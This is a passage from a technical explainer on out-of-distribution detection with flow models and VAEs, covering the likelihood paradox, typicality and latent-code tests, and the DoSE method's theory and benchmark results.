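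Coupling layers can predict pixels in unfamiliar images because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in any photograph or drawing. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP, a predecessor of Glow, on FashionMNIST with a checkerboard mask hiding every other pixel. The coupling layers predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits well, although the model had never seen a digit. The scales were largest in backgrounds and other patches of uniform colour.

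A flow can also predict hidden pixels without using their neighbours. When the group alternately hid the top and bottom halves of the image, the first layer predicted its half poorly, but the next layers reconstructed theirs almost perfectly, even for digits. The first layer had encoded information about the top half into the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it.

Blocking these shortcuts helped, but not in every case. One change made information pass through three coupling layers before it could affect the part of the image it came from. Another put a narrow bottleneck in the networks that compute s and t. Either change made the average likelihood of FashionMNIST higher than that of MNIST, reversing the usual failure. For flows trained on CelebA, the likelihood of SVHN was roughly equal to that of CelebA with the first change and still slightly higher with the bottleneck.

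The group improved detection more by training flows on 1,792 features from an image classifier instead of on pixels. AUROCs were close to 1 for the flows trained on CelebA and SVHN features, but only 0.73 for the flow trained on CIFAR-10 features and tested against SVHN.

### Entropy and the likelihood gap

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, describe the reversal in terms of entropy. They start from an identity that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem published in 2022. For a training distribution P, an OOD distribution Q and a model p,

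$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p]=\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p)-\mathrm{KL}(P\|p)+H(Q)-H(P).$$

If Q has much lower entropy than P, the left side can be negative even when the model fits P well. The identity also suggests that raising the entropy of the OOD images should restore the expected order. Kim and Yoon added Gaussian noise to SVHN images and scored them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The likelihood's AUROC rose to nearly 1 once the noise's standard deviation reached about 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or two to three of the 256 brightness levels. This sensitivity is expected under the forecasting account, because even faint noise makes a very precise forecast inaccurate.

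Entropy differences only partly explain how well a model detects OOD inputs. In another experiment, the OOD inputs were pure noise of increasing strength. The model trained on CelebA detected the noise at about the same strength as the SVHN model and at a lower strength than the CIFAR-10 model, although CelebA and CIFAR-10 have comparable entropy. Detection also depends on the term KL(Q‖p), which is unknown because Q is unknown.

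A real detector cannot add noise only to OOD images, so Kim and Yoon's method adds more noise to images that are less similar to the training data, as measured by a separate, pretrained network. On CIFAR-10 → SVHN, this raised the likelihood's AUROC from 0.026 to 0.992. However, the similarity score alone reached 0.995. The likelihood also reached 0.994 when the flow was given only the noise, without the image, so the flow could only have been responding to the strength of the noise.

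The problem seems much rarer outside images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) tested 47 tabular datasets and found no case in which the likelihood failed clearly while most other detectors did better. The paper attributes this to the data's lower dimension and weaker correlations between features. Its flow was NICE, whose log-determinant is the same for every input, so the likelihood ranked inputs exactly as the latent density did. It still had the highest mean AUROC of 14 methods (0.858).

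### Two abnormal parts with an ordinary total

On images, shifts in the latent log-density and the log-determinant can cancel. Suppose that familiar inputs have latent log-densities of −100 ± 5 nats and log-determinants of 60 ± 5 nats (mean ± standard deviation), and that the two terms vary independently. The log-likelihood then has a mean of −40 nats and a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 nats.

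An input with a latent log-density of −130 and a log-determinant of 90 also has a log-likelihood of −40. It passes the likelihood threshold, and its typicality score is zero, the least suspicious value possible. But its latent log-density and log-determinant are each six standard deviations from their averages. If both were Gaussian, fewer than one familiar input in a thousand trillion would lie this far from the centre.

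The total is still useful when both parts deviate from their averages in the same direction. For an input at (−110, 50), each part is only two standard deviations below average, but the total of −60 is 2.8 standard deviations below average.

If the latent log-density is plotted against the log-determinant, inputs with equal likelihoods lie on a line of slope −1. A likelihood threshold accepts everything on the high-likelihood side of one such line. The typicality test accepts the strip between two such lines, which extends without limit in both directions, so an OOD input can lie any distance along the strip without being flagged. A rule that checks both terms, as DoSE does, can instead accept a bounded region around the training data.

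Morningstar and colleagues drew these regions for the Glow trained on CelebA, setting each rule to reject 10% of the faces. The first two rules accepted many CIFAR-10 images, which are displaced along the strip. The likelihood's AUROC was 0.404, worse than guessing. DoSE's boundary excluded far more CIFAR-10 images because it closes off the strip on both sides of the faces.

### Tests that use only the latent code

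Another way to avoid cancellation is to drop the log-determinant and test the code alone. The simplest such test compares the length of the code with √d, the radius of the Gaussian shell:

$$S(z)=\bigl|\,\|z\|-\sqrt d\,\bigr|$$

This is essentially a typicality test on the latent log-density, which depends only on the length. Kim and Yoon compared it with the likelihood and the ordinary typicality test on ResFlow, a flow built from residual networks instead of coupling layers. The table gives some of their AUROCs.

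| Pair | Likelihood | Typicality of likelihood | Latent length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.026 | 0.887 | 0.934 |
| CelebA → SVHN | 0.016 | 0.949 | 0.941 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.990 |
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.608 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.635 | 0.363 | 0.378 |
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.207 |
| MNIST → FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.006 |

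The latent length does well when SVHN is one of the datasets and poorly elsewhere. The 0.006 in the last row means that images of clothes almost always have codes closer to the ideal radius, √d, than familiar digits do. The flow evidently does not map the digits to that radius, so it would be safer to compare the length with its average on the training data than with √d.

Even with a better reference value, the length of a latent code doesn't measure its direction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty* (Osada, Takahashi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the five-dimensional code (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0), which has exactly the expected length although one coordinate accounts for all of it. The equivalent in 3,072 dimensions would have one coordinate at 55.4 standard deviations and all the others at zero. It would look nothing like a random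 draw, but the latent density could not distinguish it from a typical draw of the same length, because a standard Gaussian has the same density in every direction at a given length.

Their alternative uses the whole code. It shifts the code along its own direction by an amount that grows with the square of the difference between the code's length and √d, decodes the result, and measures how far the decoded image is from the original. Even without the shift, rounding errors prevent a flow from inverting exactly, and the group expects these errors to be larger for images unlike the training data. On full-size ImageNet photographs, their methods averaged an AUROC above 0.95.

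Zhang and colleagues showed that the length test can fail on real images. They encoded OOD images with a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, rescaled each code to length √d, and decoded it again. The new images looked much like the originals, but their latent densities were ordinary.

Their own test measures how far the distribution of codes diverges from the base. An invertible map preserves the KL divergence between two distributions, so if familiar and unfamiliar images differ greatly, their codes must differ just as much. Since training brings the familiar codes close to the base distribution, the unfamiliar ones should be far from it as a group, whatever their likelihoods. For a batch of codes with mean μ̃ and covariance Σ̃ in n dimensions, the test computes the KL divergence of a fitted Gaussian from the standard one:

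$$\tfrac12\left\{-\log|\tilde\Sigma|+\operatorname{Tr}(\tilde\Sigma)+\tilde\mu^{\top}\tilde\mu-n\right\}$$

This test is sensitive to correlations between coordinates, which were stronger for OOD datasets in all of the group's experiments. The codes also preserved the style of a dataset. The group fitted a Gaussian to a CIFAR-10 model's codes for notMNIST letters, and samples decoded from that Gaussian looked like blurred letters. On batches, the test's AUROC was near 1 for almost every pair of datasets.

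A single image has only one code, which isn't enough to estimate a covariance, so Zhang and colleagues cut the code into many short pieces and treat them as a batch. This would catch the code with one huge coordinate, because most positions within the pieces would have zero variance and the divergence would be infinite. But the theoretical guarantee applies to whole distributions, and an individual OOD image can still have pieces with an ordinary mean and covariance. The test also leaves out the log-determinant, the term that shifted most between CIFAR-10 and SVHN in Glow.

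## How does DoSE turn several statistics into one test?

A detector that uses both terms of a flow, or five statistics of a VAE, must combine them into one score before applying a threshold. The statistics have different scales, and for each one, a value that is too high or too low can be suspicious. The density of states estimator (DoSE) handles both problems by replacing each value with a measure of how common that value is in the training data.

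### The density of states

The name comes from statistical physics. A gas can be in an enormous number of microstates, each of which specifies the position and velocity of every particle. As the lecture notes *Density of states and velocity distribution* explain, the Boltzmann distribution gives the probability of one microstate, which is not yet the probability of an energy. That also depends on the density of states g(E), the number of microstates per unit of energy near E:

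$$P(E)\propto g(E)\,e^{-E/\tau},$$

where τ is the temperature in units of energy. The exponential is greatest at the lowest energy, but so few microstates have that energy that the gas almost never does.

The Gaussian shell is the same effect, with u = −log p(x) as the energy. In an appendix, Morningstar and colleagues derive the distribution of u for a standard Gaussian in D dimensions:

$$p(u)=e^{-u}\cdot\frac{(2\pi)^{D/2}}{\Gamma(D/2)}\left(u-\tfrac{D}{2}\log 2\pi\right)^{D/2-1}$$

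The factor e^{−u} is the density at a single point, and the rest measures how much space has that value of u.

A likelihood threshold uses only the first factor, while DoSE estimates the whole product from data. Morningstar and colleagues call this product the "probability of the model probability". In physics terms, it is P(E) rather than the density of states g(E), because the training inputs already occur in proportion to their probability. DoSE can estimate the same kind of probability for any other number computed from an input.

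Which statistic to use depends on the input. In the 100-dimensional example, the origin has a norm of 0, whereas ordinary draws have norms near 10. Its largest coordinate is also unusual at 0, because the chance that all 100 coordinates of a draw are at or below zero is 2 to the power −100. But a detector that checked only the first coordinate would rate the origin as ordinary, because 0 is the most common value for that coordinate.

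### The procedure

DoSE takes six steps:

1. Hold out a random 10% of the training set and train the generative model on the rest.
2. Compute the chosen statistics for every input in the training portion.
3. Fit a density estimator or a one-class support vector machine to these values.
4. Use it to score the training inputs and the held-out inputs. A low score means that the input's statistics are rare.
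5. Compare the two sets of scores, to check that the model has not memorised its training data.
6. Choose a tolerable false-alarm rate and set the threshold so that this share of the held-out inputs falls below it.

With 50,000 images, for example, the model trains on 45,000, and the other 5,000 are held out to set the threshold. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is just above the 50th-lowest held-out score. No step requires class labels or OOD examples.

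### DoSE-KDE: adding up log-densities

The first version of DoSE fits a separate kernel density estimate (KDE) to each statistic. A KDE places a narrow bell curve on every training value and averages the curves. For statistic T_j and training inputs x₁ to x_n, the estimated density at a value t is

$$\hat q_j(t)=\frac{1}{n h_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi\!\left(\frac{t-T_j(x_i)}{h_j}\right),$$

where φ is the standard normal density and the bandwidth h_j sets the width of the curves. Morningstar and colleagues use the default settings of the software library SciPy, which make the bandwidth about 0.12 standard deviations for 45,000 training values. The score adds the log-densities of all the statistics:

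$$S_{\mathrm{KDE}}(x)=\sum_j \log \hat q_j\bigl(T_j(x)\bigr)$$

The invented flow from the previous section shows how this works, with the input whose abnormal parts of −130 and 90 add up to an ordinary total. Using a Gaussian curve in place of each KDE gives these log-densities:

| Statistic | Training values | Input | Log-density at the input | Log-density at the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
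| Latent log-density | −100 ± 5 | −130 | −20.5 | −2.5 |
| Log-determinant | 60 ± 5 | 90 | −20.5 | −2.5 |
| Log-likelihood | −40 ± 7.1 | −40 | −2.9 | −2.9 |
| Sum | | | −43.9 | −7.9 |

About 1% of familiar inputs score below −15.3, so a detector with that threshold flags this one easily.

A real KDE would give the input an even lower density, because beyond the outermost training value the density falls off as steeply as a single narrow kernel. If that value is 4.2 standard deviations from the average, which is typical for 45,000 Gaussian draws, the log-density at six standard deviations is about −130 instead of −20.5.

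The formula for the score in the paper's appendix adds the densities rather than their logarithms. The main text specifies log-densities, so this is presumably a slip, but it makes a large difference. With logarithms, one very rare value is enough to make the score very low. Without them, the two abnormal parts of the example add almost nothing to the sum, and the ordinary total adds 0.056. About 2% of familiar inputs have a lower sum, so a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% would accept the input, even if the two parts were moved further out in opposite directions.

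Large penalties also protect the score from useless statistics. A statistic that has the same standard normal distribution on familiar and unfamiliar inputs adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.7 nats. Ten thousand of them add about 71 nats of noise, yet Morningstar and colleagues found that adding ten thousand lowered the AUROC on FashionMNIST → MNIST by only about 1%. The scores of clothes and digits must therefore have differed by hundreds of nats, which the steep tails of a KDE make possible.

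### DoSE-SVM: one boundary for all statistics

The second version treats an input's statistics as a single vector t. Since some statistics vary far more than others, it first whitens them: it subtracts the training mean m, rotates the vector onto the principal components of the training data, and divides each component by its standard deviation. If the training covariance matrix is UΛUᵀ, with the principal components in U and their variances in Λ, the whitened vector is

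$$\tilde t=\Lambda^{-1/2}U^{\top}(t-m).$$

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) then learns a region that contains much of the whitened training data. It maps each vector into a high-dimensional space through a function Φ and looks for a plane that separates the data from the origin by as wide a margin as possible:

$$\min_{v,\,\xi,\,\rho}\;\tfrac12\lVert v\rVert^2-\rho+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad v\cdot\Phi(\tilde t_i)\ge\rho-\xi_i,\;\;\xi_i\ge 0$$

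The slack ξ_i allows training input i to fall on the wrong side, and ν limits the share of inputs that may do so. The solution never requires Φ itself, only a kernel k that measures the similarity of two vectors, usually exp(−γ‖a − b‖²). The score is

$$S_{\mathrm{SVM}}(x)=\sum_{i}\alpha_i\,k(\tilde t_i,\tilde t)-\rho,$$

where the weights α_i are zero for training inputs well inside the region. The group used the defaults of the library scikit-learn, where ν is 0.5, so the SVM's own boundary may exclude up to half of the training data. This does no harm, because DoSE sets its own threshold on the score.

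With the latent log-density and log-determinant as the two statistics, the example input lies at a whitened distance of √(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.5 from the centre. The farthest of 45,000 familiar inputs would usually be at about 4.6. Every kernel value is therefore nearly zero, and the score is close to −ρ, the lowest possible. Any input far outside the training data gets about the same score. Zhang and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper on the failures of deep generative models that a one-class SVM estimates where the data lie, not how dense they are, which is sufficient if OOD inputs never fall in the same region.

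### Statistics that depend on one another

The product of the statistics' densities is their joint density only if the statistics are independent. Morningstar and colleagues state this assumption, but their own statistics violate it. Glow's log-likelihood is the sum of its other two statistics, so the three values always lie on a plane. A VAE's KL is its cross-entropy minus its entropy, which confines the five values to four dimensions. In both cases, the joint distribution has no density over the full space.

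Counting the total as well as its parts gives DoSE-KDE an unplanned weighting, which penalizes deviations that change the likelihood more than deviations that cancel. Suppose one input to the invented flow has parts of −110 and 50, and another has parts of −110 and 70. All four values are two standard deviations from average, and the parts are independent, so the two inputs are equally rare. But the first input's total is −60 and the second's is −40, and the density of the total lowers the first input's score by another 4 nats. The first scores −15.9, below the threshold of −15.3, while the second scores −11.9 and passes. This is the wrong emphasis for CelebA → CIFAR-10, where the displacement hardly changes the total.

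When statistics are correlated, however, a redundant one can help. Suppose a VAE's cross-entropy and entropy have equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.9. An input two standard deviations high on one and two low on the other looks unremarkable on each separately, but its KL is 8.9 standard deviations from the mean KL. The KL adds no information to the other two, but without it a product of separate densities cannot detect the broken correlation.

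The false-alarm rate stays correct even though the independence assumption is false, because the threshold comes from the scores of held-out inputs, whose statistics have the same dependence. The false assumption does affect which OOD inputs the detector catches. It also means that the score is not the joint probability of typicality that the paper's explanation suggests.

DoSE-SVM does not assume independence, but redundant statistics cause a problem in its whitening step. They leave one principal component with no variance, and whitening divides by that component's standard deviation. On a computer, the component contains only rounding error. Single-precision numbers of several thousand are about 0.0005 apart, and whitening would inflate errors of this size until they varied as much as the real differences between images. A VAE would have a similar problem if the entropy were computed from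 its exact formula but the KL and cross-entropy were estimated from 16 random draws. With two latent dimensions, the mismatch would have a standard deviation of 0.25 nats and would not depend on whether the input was familiar.

Morningstar and colleagues do not mention removing the redundant direction. Dropping one of Glow's three statistics would lose nothing in DoSE-SVM, because the kernel uses only distances between inputs, and any two of the statistics give the same distances after whitening.

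### A bound on how often familiar inputs look atypical

Morningstar and colleagues justify their approach partly with a theorem about typicality. Let p be the true distribution of the data, H[p] its entropy, and q any other distribution over the same inputs. Their generalised typical set contains the batches of s inputs whose average negative log-density under q is within ε of H[p]:

$$\mathcal{A}=\left\{(x_1,\dots,x_s):\left|-\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}\log q(x_i)-H[p]\right|\le\epsilon\right\}$$

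Theorem 3.1 limits the probability that a batch drawn from p falls outside this set:

$$P_p\bigl((X_1,\dots,X_s)\notin\mathcal{A}\bigr)\,\epsilon^2\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q]^2+\frac1s\operatorname{Var}_p[\log q(X)]$$

Let Y be the quantity inside the absolute value signs. Its mean is the cross-entropy of p and q minus the entropy of p, which is KL[p‖q]. Its variance is Var_p[log q(X)]/s, because the inputs are independent. The mean of Y² is the squared mean of Y plus its variance, which is the right-hand side of the theorem. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds a level a with probability at most its mean divided by a. Applying this to Y² with a = ε² gives the result.

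The KL measures the model's bias, and the other term measures how much log q varies across familiar inputs. In the 100-dimensional Gaussian example, a perfect model has a KL of zero and a variance of 50. With s = 1 and ε = 20, the theorem's upper bound on the share of familiar inputs that look atypical is 12.5%. This bound is loose, since the true share is about 0.6%.

For single inputs, the perfect model does not give the smallest bound. A Gaussian with variance 4/3 in every direction has a KL of 1.88, but its log-density varies less, so the right-hand side falls from 50 to 1.88² + 28.1 ≈ 31.7. The true distribution is the best choice only for large batches, where the variance term disappears. The authors use this to explain why maximum-likelihood training, which minimises only the KL, produces poor single-input detectors.

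They also use the theorem to rule out bad choices. A statistic that equals 42 for every input gives an infinite KL, and a KDE with zero bandwidth has an erratic log-density. To compare the remaining candidates, they expand the right-hand side for s = 1 and average over m held-out inputs:

$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(\log q(x_j)\bigr)^2+2H[p]\,\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log q(x_j)+\text{constant}$$

The entropy H[p] is unknown, so the DoSE paper substitutes the entropy of the trained model. It also suggests trying a range of values, but the range is wide. For a 32 by 32 colour image with 256 brightness levels, the entropy could be anything from 0 to about 17,000 nats. In practice, several statistics had indistinguishable values of the bound, so the researchers could not tell which was most informative. They therefore used all of them instead of using the theorem to choose.

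The connection between the theorem and DoSE is loose in other ways too. The theorem concerns a distribution over inputs, whereas a KDE is a density over values of a statistic. The theorem also treats unusually high densities as atypical, while DoSE flags only low densities of the statistics. The authors call their procedure heuristic.

More importantly, every term in the bound is an average over familiar inputs, so the bound limits false alarms but not the number of OOD inputs a detector misses. In a discrete example from Zhang and colleagues, the true distribution gives equal probability to a million inputs, and 10,000 other inputs are OOD. A model moves 1% of the probability from the familiar inputs to the OOD inputs and spreads it evenly. Each OOD input now has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than a familiar one. The model's log-likelihood on familiar data falls by only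 0.01 nats, and the right-hand side of the theorem is just 0.0001. But the negative log-probability of every OOD input is exactly H[p], so they all look typical.

A close fit may also be hard to get. *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020) proves error bounds for typicality tests and reports that, on synthetic data, the typical sets of the learned and true distributions often overlapped little, even when the model could represent the true distribution. The paper proposes training several models and accepting only inputs that are typical for all of them.

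### Why no single test is enough

Zhang and colleagues proved that, in general, no test statistic is guaranteed to detect OOD inputs. For practically any statistic φ, even one computed from the true distribution P, there is another distribution Q under which φ has exactly the same distribution as under P. A test based on φ then flags inputs from Q at the same rate as inputs from P, so its AUROC is 0.5.

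One can construct Q by keeping the probability of each value of φ and redistributing probability among the inputs that share that value. This is possible unless φ almost always identifies the input uniquely. For example, if P is a standard Gaussian in two dimensions, one such Q comes from sampling a point from P and flipping the sign of its second coordinate whenever the two coordinates have different signs. All of Q's points lie in two of the four quadrants, but their distances from the origin have the same distribution as under P. The log-density under P depends only on that distance, so neither a likelihood threshold nor a typicality test can distinguish Q from P.

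The result also applies to DoSE, since its score is a single number. In this example, adding the two coordinates as further statistics would not help, because each coordinate of Q still has a standard normal distribution and only the relationship between them has changed. DoSE-SVM takes that relationship into account, but P's points are just as common in the quadrants containing Q's points as in the others. A detector designed with knowledge of Q could reach an AUROC of at most 0.75, because half of P's points lie in the same quadrants as Q's.

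Larger batches do not remove the problem. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that their typicality test becomes reliable as batches grow, but the proof does not cover OOD distributions whose typical set lies inside the model's typical set.

Every statistic misses some OOD data, so a detector that uses several is more likely to have at least one that works. Bergamin and colleagues argue this from the same theorem. They acknowledge that a combined test also depends on the OOD distribution, but hypothesize that it will do better in practice, especially where one of its statistics fails. They also criticise DoSE for ignoring prior knowledge. If only high values of a statistic are suspicious, a KDE still flags unusually low ones, which uses up part of the allowed false-alarm rate, and it requires choosing a bandwidth. Their alternative combines one-sided tests by Fisher's method, which also assumes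 independence.

Zhang and colleagues also dispute that typicality explains why DoSE works. They argue that if SVHN images lay in a high-density region of the CIFAR-10 distribution, the two distributions would overlap and perfect detection would be impossible. To show that a worse model could be a better detector, they treated a pretrained Glow as the true distribution and trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The true model's likelihood detected CelebA images with an AUROC of 0.96, while the smaller model's likelihood reached 0.98.

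They find it more plausible that house numbers have zero density under the true distribution and that the models are wrong. On this view, the model assigns unfamiliar images likelihoods that are too high, and DoSE corrects for this error by fitting a density to the training likelihoods to identify values that familiar images rarely have. If the fault lies in the model, better training could fix it. When the group trained PixelCNN++ on FashionMNIST with an added penalty on the likelihood of MNIST digits, the AUROC for those digits rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of clothes fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. This result shows what the architecture can represent, but it doesn't provide an unsupervised detector because the training requires OOD examples.

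Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, doubt that even a perfect model would be enough. They observe that an invertible re-encoding of the inputs preserves all information but changes their densities. Some re-encodings make the true density uniform, so neither a likelihood threshold nor a typicality test can flag anything. Others swap the densities of one familiar and one unfamiliar input without changing the overall distribution. Zhang and colleagues reply that inputs with zero density still have zero density after any such re-encoding.

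The choice of data encoding can affect DoSE. If a flow first undoes a re-encoding and then applies its original layers, each input keeps its latent code and latent density, so the entire change in its log-likelihood comes from the log-determinant.

### Memorisation

DoSE uses the model's training inputs to estimate which statistics are typical, so it relies on new in-distribution inputs having similar statistics. This assumption fails if the model has memorised its training images, because it then gives them higher likelihoods than new images of the same kind. A VAE that has memorised its training images also reconstructs them better.

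Suppose a flow's latent log-density averages −100 on its training inputs and −110 on new familiar ones, each with a standard deviation of 5. The average new familiar input is then two standard deviations below the training average, while an OOD input at −100 gets the best possible score. Setting the threshold on held-out inputs keeps the false-alarm rate correct, but the threshold must be low enough to admit values around −110 and below, so the detector accepts more OOD inputs.

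Morningstar and colleagues check for this by comparing the DoSE-KDE scores of training and held-out inputs. They measure the difference with the expected calibration error, which researchers normally use to compare a classifier's confidence with its accuracy. Without countermeasures, both Glow and the VAEs showed what the group calls an extreme capacity for memorisation.

To limit memorisation in Glow, the group added an L2 penalty (the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a constant) to the training loss. They tried constants from 0.001 to 0.1 and found that 0.05 and 0.1 did this without making the model worse at modelling images.

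For the VAEs, they changed the training schedule in two ways. During the first epoch (one pass through the training data), the decoder learned from latent values drawn from the prior, which kept the early training signal to the encoder small. They then used reverse β-annealing, where β is the weight of the KL in the training objective. β started at 100 and halved every three epochs, passing 1 after about 20 of the 50 epochs, whereas annealing usually raises β from a low value. This kept the posterior close to the prior at first and let the encoder distinguish individual images only gradually. With these measures, the calibration error was around 1% for most models.

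These remedies qualify the paper's claim that DoSE can be "trivially applied to any existing, trained model". A model that has already memorised its training set would need retraining, or the densities would have to come from other data. Bergamin and colleagues use other data in their own method, estimating the usual values of each statistic from validation data that the model has never seen. DoSE could do the same with its held-out 10%. Five thousand values are plenty for a one-dimensional density, but the threshold should then come from a separate set of inputs.

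## How well did DoSE do in its authors' experiments?

Morningstar and colleagues trained generative models on five datasets. They used VAEs with a two-dimensional latent space for the small greyscale images of MNIST and FashionMNIST. For the colour images of CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA, they used Glow with 24 steps in three groups of eight. DoSE used five statistics per image from the VAEs and three from Glow.

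Each model then received OOD images of the size it was trained on. These came from the datasets used to train the other models, and from Omniglot (handwritten characters from many alphabets), CIFAR-100 (photographs in a hundred classes) and ImageNet32 (ImageNet photographs at 32 by 32 pixels). The OOD images also included random noise and in-distribution test images flipped left to right or upside down.

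The group compared DoSE with four other unsupervised methods: the likelihood, the typicality test on single images, the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC) and a likelihood ratio. They trained five models per dataset and used the same five to compute every method's scores, so a difference in AUROC comes from the method, not from better training. The likelihood ratio is an exception because it also needs a second, "background" model. They also tried larger latent spaces for the VAEs and report that DoSE did about as well as before while the other methods did much worse, but give no figures.

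### Results on the hard pairs

Earlier work had singled out a few pairs of datasets as difficult. The table gives the AUROCs for four of them.

| Pair | Likelihood | Typicality test | DoSE-KDE | DoSE-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.931 | 0.901 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.861 | 0.949 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.569 | 0.571 |

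DoSE's largest gain over the typicality test is on CelebA → CIFAR-10, where the shifts in Glow's two terms nearly cancel in the total. The two versions of DoSE also differ most on this pair, as would be expected if DoSE-KDE loses sensitivity by including the total, which looks normal, along with the two abnormal terms.

DoSE remains close to chance at detecting CIFAR-100 images with a model trained on CIFAR-10. Both datasets are subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images and differ only in the classes they cover. Even when Nalisnick and colleagues gave their typicality test batches of 150 images, it flagged only about 20% of the CIFAR-100 batches.

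DoSE also did better than the likelihood on pairs where the likelihood already ranked the images in the right order. On CIFAR-10 → CelebA, the typicality test scored 0.848, below the likelihood's 0.914, but DoSE-KDE reached 0.976 and DoSE-SVM 0.995. On CIFAR-10 → ImageNet32, DoSE-KDE scored 0.914 and DoSE-SVM 0.930, compared with 0.794 for the likelihood and 0.754 for the typicality test. So on these pairs, a detector can flag unusually high values as well as unusually low ones without losing accuracy, provided it uses the likelihood's component terms as well as the total.

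Later reruns have produced lower scores. For example, *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) measured 0.802 for DoSE-KDE on CIFAR-10 → SVHN with a flow-matching model, a newer kind of flow. Bomatter and colleagues also warn that resizing images can make detection trivially easy. One detector's developers had enlarged the smaller images, which blurred them, and its AUROC between CIFAR-10 and CelebA fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when they shrank the larger images instead. Morningstar's Glow models all work at 32 by 32 pixels, so the CelebA photographs had to be shrunk, which is safer than enlarging the smaller images.

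A detector with an AUROC of 0.97 can still miss many OOD inputs if its threshold is strict. Suppose the scores of in-distribution and OOD inputs both follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, and the threshold allows 1% false alarms. The detector would then catch about 65% of OOD inputs at an AUROC of 0.973, 49% at 0.949, 21% at 0.861 and 2% at 0.571. DoSE's actual scores have long tails, so its detection rates could be quite different.

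All five runs of DoSE-KDE beat all five runs of each competitor, and the authors put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.003. That is close to 1 in 252, the chance that five scores picked at random from ten are the five highest. But the methods share five models, so their scores are not independent. If chance could only swap two methods' scores within each model, the probability would be 1 in 32. Both calculations cover only luck in training, and a different choice of datasets could matter more.

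### Where DoSE ties or loses

For the Glow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, the likelihood had an AUROC of 0.990, DoSE-KDE 0.988 and DoSE-SVM 0.962. This means that DoSE-SVM puts 3.8% of pairs of one SVHN and one CIFAR-10 image in the wrong order, compared with 1.0% for the likelihood. Like the typicality test, DoSE does worse than the likelihood when OOD images really are less likely, because its rule is two-sided.

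DoSE also did worse than the likelihood at detecting flipped digits. With the VAE trained on MNIST, the AUROC on mirror-image digits was 0.839 for the likelihood and 0.861 for WAIC, but 0.760 for DoSE-KDE and 0.812 for DoSE-SVM. The gap was smaller on upside-down digits, with 0.838 for the likelihood, 0.818 for DoSE-KDE and 0.830 for DoSE-SVM.

On flipped CIFAR-10 photographs, every method performed near chance, with AUROCs from 0.499 to 0.507 for mirror images and from 0.501 to 0.533 for upside-down ones. It's debatable whether a detector should flag the mirror images at all, since a mirrored photograph of a ship still looks ordinary. Most digits, however, look wrong in a mirror, and the best AUROC on mirrored SVHN house numbers was still only 0.520, from DoSE-KDE.

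On CIFAR-10 → SVHN, the group observed that many of the images DoSE most confidently classified as OOD seemed to have strong colour contrast. The typicality test's false alarms were mostly photographs with very uniform or very noisy backgrounds, which have the highest and lowest likelihoods, respectively.

The paper summarises these results with average ranks: 1.2 for each version of DoSE, 2.2 for the likelihood, 2.7 for the typicality test, 3.06 for WAIC and 4.19 for the likelihood ratio. The likelihood comes second despite its AUROC of 0.064 on CIFAR-10 → SVHN because ranks don't reflect how badly a method fails, and many of the pairs are easy. On noise, for instance, the likelihood, the typicality test and DoSE all score between 0.997 and 1.000.

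### WAIC, a baseline that others could not reproduce

WAIC combines several models trained independently on the same data:

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x)=\mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]-\operatorname{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

The mean and variance are calculated across the models, and a low score suggests that the input is out-of-distribution. The models should give similar values for inputs like those they were all trained on, but their values may vary more for other inputs, which lowers the score through the variance term.

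*WAIC, but Why?* introduced WAIC to OOD detection. In its experiments, an ensemble of five Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 separated SVHN perfectly, although a single model's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.075. This surprised the authors because, when they fitted an ensemble of Gaussians to Gaussian data, WAIC was highest at the origin, just like the likelihood, so it should have missed images whose likelihoods are too high. They hypothesized that the likelihoods of SVHN images depend heavily on a model's random starting point and settings, and therefore vary across the five models.

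Other groups did not get the same result. Nalisnick and colleagues used five Glow models and found that the WAIC scores of SVHN images overlapped with or exceeded those of CIFAR-10 images. Neither the original paper's optimiser nor its early-stopping rule made a difference. Morningstar's group measured 0.143 (their paper's text gives 0.06, which does not match its table), and Bomatter and colleagues measured 0.332 with five flow-matching models.

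DoSE's lead over WAIC depends on the failure to reproduce WAIC's original results. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the original WAIC figures were 1.000 on SVHN, 0.997 on CelebA and 0.956 on ImageNet32, all slightly above DoSE's best results on the same pairs (0.973, 0.995 and 0.930). Several groups could not reproduce the SVHN figure, so the lower WAIC figures are probably more reliable, but the difference shows how much an ensemble method's results can vary between implementations.

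### The likelihood ratio on unsuitable models

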